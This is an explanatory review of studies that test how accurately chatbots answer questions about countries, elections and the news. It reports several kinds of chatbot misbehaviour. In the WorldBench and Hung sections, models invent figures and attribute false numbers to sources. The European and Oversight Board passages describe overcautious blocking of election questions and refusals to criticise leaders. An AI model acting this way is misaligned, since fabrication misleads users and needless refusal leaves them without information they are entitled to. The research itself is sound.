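To measure accuracy, researchers ask a chatbot questions with known answers, such as what share of a parliament's members are women or when voter registration closes, and compare its replies with official records. The comparison is needed because a chatbot can cite a reputable newspaper and still give the wrong date. Open-ended questions, such as whether a government is weakening the courts, need expert raters instead.

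A wrong reply can come from missing or outdated training text, from a false report in that text, or from a failed search. Most tests record only that the reply was wrong, so readers must infer the cause from the kind of question and the set-up.

### Statistics for about 200 countries

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes for nearly every country, including population, unemployment and the percentage of women in parliament. Each statistic covers about 200 countries, which gave 2,225 questions per model. The wording stayed the same from country to country.

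If $a$ is the model's figure and $b$ is the World Bank's, averaged over the past three years, the error is

$$\text{error}=\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

Suppose women hold 30% of the seats in a parliament and the model answers 20%. The error is 10/30, or 0.33. If the model answers 45%, the error is 15/45, which is also 0.33. A perfect answer scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1.

The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia. For Sub-Saharan Africa it was about 1.5 times as high, or roughly 0.47. If women hold 30% of the seats in a parliament, a model with an error of 0.316 would answer about 20% or 44%, and one with an error of 0.47 would answer about 16% or 57%. The World Bank counts only Bermuda, Canada and the United States as North America, but the average for Europe and Central Asia, which covers far more countries, is almost the same. The 15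 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and every model did worse on some regions than on others.

Some of these questions are easier to answer for rich countries. For example, nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that always answers 100% will be right about Denmark and badly wrong about Chad. However, Moayeri and colleagues found similar gaps when they looked at each statistic separately, so easier questions probably don't explain all of the difference.

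*WorldBench* told models to reply with only a number, which gave them little chance to express doubt. It also left out the 11% of replies from which its software could not extract a number, so a model that declined to answer was not penalized. Some models attributed false figures to the World Bank. All 20 models are now old, and 15 were fairly small ones that anyone could download. The best models made much smaller errors than the average. A current chatbot could also look up most of these figures with one search, so *WorldBench* is better evidence of uneven training than of how often today's products are wrong.

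*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) reports a similar test of four newer and much larger models: Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. The questions were about AI in different countries, such as whether the government had published an AI strategy, how many AI laws it had passed and how many AI patents its inventors had filed. They covered 2010 to 2023, years that fall within all four models' training text. Each model answered about 2,990 questions in three different wordings, giving 35,880 answers in total.

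| Type of answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| A figure within 10% of the recorded one | 27.4 |
| A figure further off | 71.8 |
| An answer about another country, year or statistic | 0.5 |
| A vague description without a figure | 0.4 |
| An admission that the model did not know | Under 0.1 |

When these models lacked a fact, they almost always gave a number anyway, even though the basic wording called for one only "if the information is available to you". Fewer than 36 of the 35,880 answers indicated that the model lacked the information.

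Hung labels all the figures in the second row "confident fabrication", which is too strong for near misses. If the recorded value is 100 and the model gives 112, the answer counts as fabricated, but its error under the *WorldBench* formula would be only 0.11. The label also covers figures that a model might have taken from an older edition or a different source. Even so, near misses are unlikely to account for the whole 71.8%, since models almost never came within 10% on questions about computing power and model size.

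Hung asked 5% of the questions twice and found that the results matched 90% of the time. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor way to catch an invented figure, at least at Hung's settings, which minimize random variation. The wording of the question mattered more. When Hung asked only for the number, 75.9% of answers had a wrong figure, but this fell to 67.0% when the question asked how a country compared with its regional average.

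Models gave accurate figures for 35.1% of questions about Africa and 24.4% of those about Europe, the reverse of what Hung expected. Hung suggests that the 10% margin favours countries with small numbers. This is not quite right, because a proportional margin treats 40 against 44 the same as 40,000 against 44,000. But many countries have passed no AI laws, and a model can get those right by guessing zero. Hung also suggests that some of the hardest questions, such as those about computing power, apply almost only to a few rich countries. That must explain some of the difference, but the odds of a wrong figure were still about half as high for African countries after Hung adjusted for the broad theme of the question.

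Neither study gives a general error rate for a region, because a model may estimate Kenya's population well but its patents poorly. The two studies also asked about different things, and *WorldBench* measures how far off the figures were, while Hung counts how many fell within a margin.

### The same facts in different languages

A model can also give different answers about one country depending on the language of the question. To measure this, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, built XNationQA, a test covering 1,760 facts about Japan, India, China, Germany, Spain, Russia, Mexico, the United States and Britain. The researchers wrote four versions of a question about each fact and translated them so that each was available in seven languages, for a total of 49,280 questions.

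Each question offers four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The questions ask when a war began, when a leader was born, or where a monument or national park is. For dates, the wrong options are 5 to 10 years from the right one. The table shows average results across the nine countries on two of the four topics for GPT-4, the most accurate of the eight main models overall.

| Prompt language | Locations of monuments (% correct) | Leaders' birth years (% correct) |
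|---|---|---|
| English | 96.1 | 62.3 |
| German | 95.7 | 62.3 |
| Spanish | 96.4 | 63.3 |
| Russian | 92.0 | 55.7 |
| Japanese | 92.2 | 48.0 |
| Hindi | 87.9 | 47.3 |
| Chinese | 80.8 | 48.3 |

Models often did better in English than in a country's main language, even on questions about that country. For example, they often answered questions about India more accurately in English than in Hindi. But they didn't consistently do better on Western countries, and some scored higher on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain. All nine countries are large and well documented, so this result does not conflict with the gap Moayeri and colleagues found for Sub-Saharan Africa.

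When a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Hindi, the fact was in its training, but the model failed to use it in Hindi. This differs from missing knowledge, and an outside reader can often get around it by asking in English. For some smaller models, the problem seems to have been the language or the format of the test. Mixtral got 89% of leaders' birth years right in English but only 9% in Hindi. Blind guessing would have scored 25%, so it probably often failed to pick any of the options.

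The design may favour English slightly because Tanwar and colleagues took their lists of leaders, wars and places from English Wikipedia and translated the questions with Google Translate and GPT-4. Language experts rated a sample of the translated questions 4.55 out of 5 on average for grammar and clarity, so bad translation is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

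Birth years and facts about monuments also appear in encyclopaedias in many languages. A minister's resignation last week may have appeared only in the local press, and English questions about Hungary returned far fewer articles from Hungarian-language newsrooms. Asking in English may therefore improve accuracy on established facts and reduce it on recent ones, though no test here measures both.

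### When the available text is wrong

For a closed country, the main problem may be that much of what has been published is false. Cho, Cho and Seo (2025), in *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives*, tested how models handle rumours about North Korea. They used GPT-4 and an expert's review to choose seven false rumours and six lesser-known topics, such as the country's hidden market economy. They asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet about each topic five times in English, Chinese and Korean. They asked Qwen only in Chinese, and Solar Mini, from a South Korean company, only in Korean.

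The prompts presented the rumours as true. They began with "Apparently", stated the rumour and asked for more details, as someone might after reading a tabloid headline. Each model gave 35 answers in English about the false rumours.

| Model | Correct | Wrong or undecided | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24 | 6 | 5 |

Cho and colleagues count a refusal as a failure to give the correct answer, so Gemini has the lowest accuracy in the table. But when it did answer, it was right two times out of three, compared with 12 out of 32 for GPT-3.5. Which model did better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than none. For outside readers it usually is, because after a refusal they at least know to look elsewhere. But Cho and colleagues worry that a model that keeps declining to discuss North Korea will strengthen the impression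 that nobody can learn anything reliable about it.

False stories about the deaths of three prominent North Koreans persisted. One was that the leader, Kim Jong Un, had died or fallen gravely ill after heart surgery. Another was that the singer Hyon Song Wol had been executed, although she visited South Korea in 2018. The third was that the government had executed Kim's uncle, Jang Song Thaek, by feeding him to starving dogs. It did execute him, but not in that way. Corrections were available, but Cho and colleagues suspect that the far more numerous false reports outweighed them in the training text. More text about a country would not fix this kind of error if most of it repeated the same rumour.

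Accuracy also varied with the language of the question. Across both kinds of topic, Claude answered correctly 75% of the time in English, 72% in Korean and 57% in Chinese. Qwen did best in Chinese, with 78%. These percentages are based on small numbers of answers, and the researchers tested the models in March 2024, before most of today's chatbots existed.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news in seven languages (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). A chatbot failed if its answer contained a false claim or if it gave no response. The failure rate was 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both German and English, 39% in Italian and 34% in French.

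Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the Russian and Chinese results to low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives in those languages. Their explanation fits the evidence that chatbots cite more state-controlled outlets when asked in Russian or Chinese, but it doesn't explain why English did worse than French and Italian, which have much less text online. The amount of text in a language is evidently a poor guide to how well a chatbot handles false claims in it. English may have more pages that repeat such claims, but the audit did not test that.

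The percentages are consistent with 300 answers per language. If that is the number, English and German differed by one answer, and English and French by 26. The failure rate counts declining to answer the same as repeating propaganda, so it does not show how often the Russian answers were false.

Newer chatbots seem to handle such claims better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote based on false narratives China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution. The difference between languages may remain, since Lin and Blachez still found more false pro-China claims in Mandarin than in English in a 2026 test.

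All of these figures come from questions based on false claims. They measure how a chatbot responds to a user who has already heard a rumour, and would greatly overstate the error rate for ordinary questions about how a parliament works.

### The American midterms as a reference point

The United States is probably the most heavily documented country on the web, so a lack of text is unlikely to explain any mistakes chatbots make about its elections. The midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several audits of current chatbots, and developers had also prepared for the elections.

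Gardner (2026) describes the largest of these audits in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. An American non-profit named Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, using questions that people often type into Google.

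In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Many of the mistakes were therefore probably harmless. Across all questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim. The figures for all questions are more relevant to someone abroad, who is more likely to ask who is running than how to post a ballot.

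Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers to voting questions, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a smaller audit, run in June 2026. The researchers asked six models 15 voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. They compared each answer with a full answer that they had compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but unclear or incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. One model, Meta's Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong election date.

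GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 61% and 66%. Both audits found OpenAI's models more accurate than Anthropic's on voting questions. But de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language. They also chose states where the rules had changed or were in dispute, so the models would probably make fewer errors about a typical state.

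In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete. Another 18% were outdated or inaccurate, up from 12% in English, and the remaining 27% or so were unclear or incomplete, up from 16%. Most of the decline therefore came from details missing from the Spanish answers, such as an exception or a required step. GPT-5.5 lost 7 percentage points, while Muse Spark, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini each lost more than 20.

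In the larger audit, 32% of attempts to ask voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. The Spanish test covered only four questions in three states. Spanish is one of the best-represented languages online, so the gap might well be wider for someone asking in Khmer.

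Language made much less difference when de la Fuente and colleagues tested the models on misleading claims about election fraud. In English, all six rejected most of the claims and none endorsed more than 4% of them. The overall rejection rate was similar in Spanish. Fraud claims about American elections have been debunked many times, whereas a new registration rule may be explained on only a few official pages.

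Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' objections from an NPR report. Anthropic said that the non-profit had done part of its research through Claude's programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers from the interface with those from its website and found them similar. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own test, which used such interfaces for five of its six models.

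OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to get a particular response did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. It seems to have meant NPR's own test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates. The objection is fair for that test but irrelevant to whether a registration deadline was correct. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Other audits found quite different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. In early 2024, workshop participants rated more than half of five models' answers about American elections as inaccurate (Fortune, 2024). Some of the drop from more than half to 13.9% is probably real improvement, but it's impossible to tell how much because the questions,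 the judges and the definition of an error all changed.

### Elections in other countries

Few tests check what chatbots say about elections, parties or officeholders in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Brazil, which held a general election in October 2026, is the main exception. Between 24 June and 1 July, researchers from Ekō, a campaign group, asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI the same 25 questions while posing as three voters with different political views. *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), an editorial in the newspaper Diário da Região, describes two serious errors by Meta AI.

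Meta AI denied in one answer that former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted or jailed over the attempted coup. That would have been correct at the start of 2025, so the likely cause is outdated knowledge. In another answer, it stated that a parliamentary inquiry had confirmed payments involving a banker and Bolsonaro's son Flávio, a presidential candidate. The inquiry had closed months before the connection between the two men became public, so no accurate older report could have contained that finding. The model must have invented it, combined separate stories or relied on a false page.

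These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) is more favourable overall, reporting that chatbots mostly get the facts of the election right but still cast doubt on Brazil's voting machines. Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, likewise reports that a study by InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, found answers that reinforced distrust of the electoral system. Even a factually correct answer can do this. According to the Brazilian Report, the electoral court saw little reason to worry.

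ITS Rio, a research institute, does the most regular monitoring in Brazil. It tracks seven chatbots' answers about the presidential and state elections, checking for false information, the quality of sources, and whether the chatbots rank candidates, which Brazil's electoral court prohibits. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reported that chatbots ranked politicians in 90% of cases in the fourth round of monitoring. This figure measures compliance with the court's rule rather than factual accuracy, since a chatbot could rank candidates while describing each of them accurately.

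Comparable tests on African and Asian elections are hard to find. XNationQA includes leaders from India, Japan and China, but its questions are about when they were born, not who holds office now. There is therefore only indirect evidence of how accurately a model will answer questions about a Kenyan coalition or an Indonesian governor. *WorldBench* suggests a higher risk of error for Kenya, but Hung's results show that such a gap can disappear or reverse when the questions change.

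European tests show how much a developer's policy can affect the results. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Gemini answered only 2% of the study's election prompts and blocked the rest. ChatGPT blocked few, but it sometimes gave wrong answers, including that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory, when Belgium and others do. A test that counted only false statements would favour Gemini, even though it told users almost nothing.

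### Telling the causes apart

The American audits suggest that failing to search the web is only a small part of the problem. In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 4.6 ran a search for 95% of prompts about the midterms, but de la Fuente and colleagues found that only 64% of its answers to voting questions in English were accurate and complete. The two sets of questions differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many errors occur after the model starts searching. Failure to search could matter more in other languages. In Gazzetta's audit, Gemini ran a search for only about a fifth of the Persian prompts.

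Web search does not reliably remove outdated information either. DeepSeek V4 Pro had access to it in the June test, but 20% of its English answers relied on past elections. The model may have searched and found old pages, or ignored newer ones in favour of what it learned in training. Either way, the answer would look as if the model had checked it.

For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) requested guides from six chatbots for addresses in every American county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not name the address's congressional district, and 22% of the rest (about 11% of all guides) named the wrong one. Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to particular web pages. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT copied the wrong district from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner,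 who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the page. Another site largely produced with AI was one of the chatbots' most frequent sources.

The guides also contained other kinds of mistakes. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Claude named two Wyoming politicians as rivals for the US Senate, when one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction. Claude had found current candidates but matched them to the wrong office. Google's AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and said that Steny Hoyer, the member of Congress there, faced a challenger, although he had announced his retirement in January.

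Bad pages about a smaller country may have more influence because there are fewer good ones. An error on a little-known site about Georgia can survive even though the state publishes its own electoral maps. If a country's authorities publish little online, such a site might be the only result of an English search about a local election.

*Polistemics* (2026) tests how three recent models describe parties' positions in the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. The models received different sets of controlled evidence instead of live search results, which vary, so the test isolates how they use the pages they are given. They had trouble when the evidence was inconclusive, and their mistakes varied by party in ways that reflected both their earlier training and the language. Better search results would therefore prevent some errors, such as the one about Burke County, but a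 model may still fill in a party's position from memory when the documents don't settle it.

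## Expert ratings of answers about many countries

Tests with fixed answers can show whether a chatbot knows when Egypt last held an election. But people who know the country have to read and rate the chatbot's whole account of that election to judge whether it would lead a reader to think the opposition had a fair chance. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) organised such ratings for 15 countries. They worked for the centre that also runs the AI Information Map. The finished report is dated 12 February 2026 (Media and Journalism Research Center, *Integrity and Verification Note*, 2026), but the answers are from 2025.

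The researchers chose two sensitive topics per country, such as elections and LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt, or healthcare and drug use in Romania, for a total of 30 country-topic pairs. They put short, neutral questions in English and local languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok.

One group of experts wrote or checked a one-paragraph reference text on each topic. A separate group read those texts for orientation and then scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on four scales, so nobody compared a chatbot's answer with their own writing.

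| Scale | What earns a high score | Highest country averages | Lowest averages reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Descriptive wording, no advocacy | UK 4.69, Spain 4.38 | Argentina and Indonesia 3.75 |
| Factuality | Correct, precise facts, dates, names and causes | Brazil and Egypt 4.38, Canada and Japan 4.25 | Mexico, Romania and Colombia 3.75–3.81 |
| Balance | Fair treatment of all relevant sides and actors | Brazil 4.12, Spain 3.94 | Peru 3.38, France and India 3.50 |
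| Tone | Restrained style, fit for professional use | UK 4.56, Spain 4.38 | Argentina and Indonesia 4.00 |

Each answer's overall score is the average of its ratings on the four scales. Answers about Britain, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged above 4.10, while those about Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico averaged at or just below 3.88. Among the groups of topics, social policy scored highest, at about 4.13, while historical memory and corruption scored about 3.98.

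These overall scores make the answers look better informed than they are, because half of the total comes from neutrality and tone, which both measure how an answer sounds. An answer that scores 5 on each of those but only 3 on factuality and 3 on balance still gets 4.0 overall. High scores for neutrality and tone are unsurprising, since developers train chatbots to sound measured. Factuality and balance matter more to a reader who doesn't know the country.

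### Institutions and power

The raters also wrote notes on how each answer differed from the reference text, and these are more informative than the scores. In one country after another, chatbots described institutions (offices, laws and procedures) well but were much weaker on power, meaning who uses those institutions, against whom and by what means.

Several chatbots described Egypt as having tightly controlled multiparty elections, a dominant presidency and a central role for the army and security services. They often mentioned the 2019 constitutional amendments, which extended presidential terms. But they varied in how clearly they explained why nobody but the incumbent can win. The reference texts gave detailed reasons, including the disqualification of candidates, control of the media, harassment of opposition organisers and the jailing of particular challengers. The chatbots correctly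 described Saudi Arabia's monarchy and its consultative assemblies but were more cautious about patronage and coercion.

In India, "bulldozer justice" is the practice of demolishing the homes or shops of people whom the authorities accuse of crimes. The chatbots' answers described it as a contested law-and-order tactic, but some left out the parties and chief ministers behind it or the communities that lost their homes. On West Papua, where Indonesia faces a long-running independence movement, the answers mentioned "long-standing tensions" and conflicts over self-determination, but did not fully convey the many allegations in local and specialist reporting of abuses by the security forces, information blackouts and the exploitation of resources.

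Romania's case shows that the problem goes beyond authoritarian rule and armed conflict. The chatbots accurately described a health system centred on hospitals, with low spending by EU standards, staff leaving for other countries and patients making informal payments. They largely left out the series of hospital fires, the scandals over infections caught in hospital, the patients who had to bring their own supplies and the corruption cases. Readers relying on these answers would learn that the system was short of money but would have little idea why Romanians distrust it.

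Even answers about Britain had a mild form of this problem. The chatbots did very well on how the National Health Service works, but on immigration few gave details of the abandoned plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda or its cost.

Omissions like these make countries sound more alike than they are. For example, two countries can both have a constitutional court and regular elections even though only one government jails its opponents.

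The answers may be vague because a model is more likely to reproduce a description of how Romania pays for its hospitals than the details of a hospital fire. The description changes little from year to year and appears on many websites, whereas the details are mostly in Romanian news reports from a few weeks. The questions asked for brief descriptions, which could also explain some of the vagueness, but this is a less likely cause because the reference texts were also a single paragraph long and included the names and events.

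Developers may also have made their models cautious about criticising rulers. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that they were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that a model declined to criticise leaders including Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Such caution would fit the thin Saudi answers. However, asking for criticism is different from asking for a neutral description, and caution about repressive governments cannot explain the gaps in the Romanian answers. It also fits poorly with the chatbots' answers about LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt, since several described police raids, online entrapment and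 forced medical examinations in detail.

### Egypt above Romania and Mexico

Chatbots did not simply do better on Western countries. Egypt scored 4.38 on factuality, while Romania, an EU member, scored no more than 3.81. Mexico, which borders the United States, was in the same low band as Romania. In the ratings for balance, France tied with India near the bottom. Dragomir and colleagues conclude that Britain, Spain, Canada and Japan are better served than Indonesia, Argentina or Peru. That is accurate for those countries, but it leaves out Brazil and Egypt, which were among the five best overall.

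Their explanation for Egypt is that human rights groups, foreign reporters and campaigners have written about the persecution of gay and transgender Egyptians for decades, which gives a model plenty of detailed text to learn from. The answers were vaguer on West Papua, where the documentation is more local and fragmented.

This is plausible for those two topics, but less so as a general rule. Dragomir and colleagues did not measure how much text exists on each topic, so they could judge which topics were well documented only after seeing the scores. Mexico is well covered in English, and Common Crawl has about six times as many pages in Spanish as in Arabic. If documentation is the reason, the scores must depend on the amount of good text about the particular topic, rather than about the country or in its language.

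The choice of topics may matter just as much. One of Mexico's topics was the judicial reform that Congress passed in September 2024, which was still taking effect when the researchers collected their answers. A model with an older training cutoff would have had trouble answering questions about it. Egypt's laws and policing practices had changed less. Each country had only two topics, so replacing one could move a country far up or down the ranking.

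The experts and the models may also have relied on the same sources. If most of what people outside the Egyptian police know about these raids comes from a few human rights organisations, then the model learned from their reports and the rater probably read them too. The chatbot could repeat a mistake in those reports, and the rater would mark it as correct. A high score would then show that the answer matched the international record, but it wouldn't be an independent check on that record.

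Romania's raters could draw on a lively domestic press as well as international reports, so a local expert would remember the hospital fires from the news and notice that they were missing. Where the press is tightly controlled, even an expert has fewer published details to compare an answer with. The chatbots may therefore have faced a stricter test on Romania than on Egypt, and a lower score for Romania doesn't necessarily mean that the answers about it were worse.

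This doesn't prove that the Egyptian ratings are too high. Many of the experts were local specialists, who may know things from interviews or personal experience that never reached the web. But the study doesn't list the sources behind each reference text, so readers can't tell how independent the experts' knowledge was. It would help to have raters mark whether they knew each claim in an answer first-hand, from local reporting or from an international report.

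### How much of the ranking could be chance

Dragomir and colleagues report averages without saying how widely the individual scores varied, which makes it hard to tell real differences between countries from chance. They also do not state how many ratings each country average is based on, but it appears to be only 16 per scale, even though they sent hundreds of prompts per topic. After rounding, all the published country averages on the four scales match a whole number divided by 16, which would be a strange coincidence otherwise. For example, 4.38 is 70/16, 3.81 is 61/16 and 4.69 is 75/16. Two topics and eight chatbots would give exactly 16 ratings per country on each scale.

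The standard error shows how far an average would typically move if the researchers collected another 16 comparable ratings. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual ratings and $n$ is their number, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The study does not report $s$, but 0.75 is a reasonable guess. A country with four 3s, eight 4s and four 5s, for example, would have an average of 4.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.73. With $s=0.75$, the standard error of a country's average is 0.75/4, or 0.19. The standard error of the difference between two countries is $\sqrt{2}$ times that, or 0.27, so a gap would have to exceed about twice this error, 0.52, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

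That threshold applies to two countries chosen before the results are known. The gap between the highest and lowest of 15 countries will be sizeable even if all 15 are really equal. The last column of the next table allows for this by giving a figure that this gap would exceed only about one time in 20 if the countries were equal.

| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error of a country's average | Gap needed, two countries chosen in advance | Gap needed, highest and lowest of 15 |
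|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

Egypt's lead over Romania or Mexico on factuality is either 0.56 or 0.63, depending on where each falls in the reported range. With a standard deviation of 0.75, that would barely count as a real difference if someone had planned the comparison in advance. But these countries stand out only because they are near opposite ends of the list, so 0.90 is the fairer threshold, and the gap is well below it. Brazil's lead over Peru on balance, 0.75, also falls short. Britain's lead over Argentina and Indonesia on neutrality, 0.94, barely passes. Smaller gaps, such as the 0.13 between Egypt and Canada on factuality, are too small to count as real differences under any of these assumptions.

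A simple ranking with Western countries on top would put Egypt clearly below Romania, so Egypt's score is good evidence against such a ranking. The score is weak evidence that chatbots are more accurate about Egypt than about Romania.

The calculation also treats the 16 ratings as independent, which is generous. The report names 17 researchers besides Dragomir to cover 15 countries and two roles, so one person may have given all of a country's ratings. A strict rater in Mexico and a lenient one in Egypt would then produce the same gap as a real difference in quality. Some raters also scored the reference texts as an internal check. Publishing those scores would help identify strict raters, because someone who gave even the expert's paragraph a 4 is probably strict.

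Differences between chatbots are easier to trust. Every chatbot answered questions on the same 30 topics, and the same people presumably rated all eight, so strict raters would lower all the scores together. Grok averaged 4.59, Gemini 4.35, ChatGPT 4.10, Perplexity 4.03, DeepSeek 3.78 and Meta AI 3.63. With the same assumed spread, a gap between two chatbots would need to be about 0.38 to be unlikely to be chance. Grok's lead over Meta AI is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but Gemini's lead over ChatGPT could be. The study does not report whether raters knew which chatbot had written an answer, and all eight companies have changed their products since.

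### Journalists' ratings in 18 countries

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, provides a much larger set of ratings. It extended the BBC's earlier test to 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The broadcasters put the same 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. A total of 271 journalists reviewed the 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

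For each of several criteria, the journalists marked an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant issue was one that could materially affect the reader, for example by misleading them about a fact.

| Problem | Answers with a significant issue (%) | Lowest and highest broadcaster (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45 | 26–67 |
| Sourcing, including no direct links | 31 | 14–51 |
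| Accuracy, including quotations | 20 | 8–40 |
| Too little context for a non-expert | 14 | 4–24 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 1–17 |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster* | 6 | 2–15 |

*As a share of answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstated the first row by claiming that assistants misrepresent news 45% of the time, whatever the language or territory. An answer could count towards the 45% just because it had no direct link. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster as a source, 15% misrepresented its content through a serious inaccuracy. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would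 have been about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

These results are compatible with the 15-country study's averages of around 4 out of 5, although they can look much worse. Five answers that score 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 for factuality average 4.0, even though one in five has a serious problem. The 15-country study also had no scale for sourcing, the most common fault here.

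Several of the worst mistakes were the kind that could mislead an outside reader. When asked who had won Portugal's parliamentary election, Copilot described the 2024 election instead of the one held the previous month. Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither bans nor permits it. Copilot told a Dutch journalist that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died in April.

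One of the 30 questions was whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of the answers to this question had a significant issue, compared with 18% of the answers on whether Turkey is in the EU. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, though SVT had only reported what others said about him. ChatGPT told a Swiss journalist that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about Hungary's rule of law, but cited an article that described the EU as reluctant to criticise. A reader who knew no Swedish or German would have had trouble catching either mistake, even after opening the links.

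The context ratings come closest to measuring the gap between describing institutions and describing power, because raters judged whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information and perspectives to understand it. Copilot had significant context issues in 23% of its answers, about twice the rate of the others. SVT's journalists thought this was probably because its answers were the shortest. In one case, it used a Czech radio debate as a source but reported only one of the two opposing views. Short answers therefore seem to lose important context, although length cannot explain everything the chatbots left out about Egypt or Romania.

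The test differed from ordinary use in ways that could have made the results better or worse. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted those blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to good reporting than usual.

### Why results differed between broadcasters

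Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers. If all of them had the same true rate of 45%, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{120}}\approx0.045$$

or 4.5 percentage points. Chance alone would then typically put the highest and lowest of the 23 sets of ratings about 18 points apart. (There were 23 because Finland's broadcaster rated answers in both Finnish and Swedish.) The actual gap was 41 points, so most of the variation must have another cause.

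The EBU and BBC warn against using the study to compare how well assistants serve different countries or languages. Ratings differed even between two broadcasters that both worked in English. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of answers, while the BBC found them in 37%. The BBC's figure includes some questions of its own, but chance would still not usually produce a 16-point gap with samples of this size. Language can't explain the gap, but the BBC's journalists may have been more lenient, or the assistants may have handled BBC articles better.

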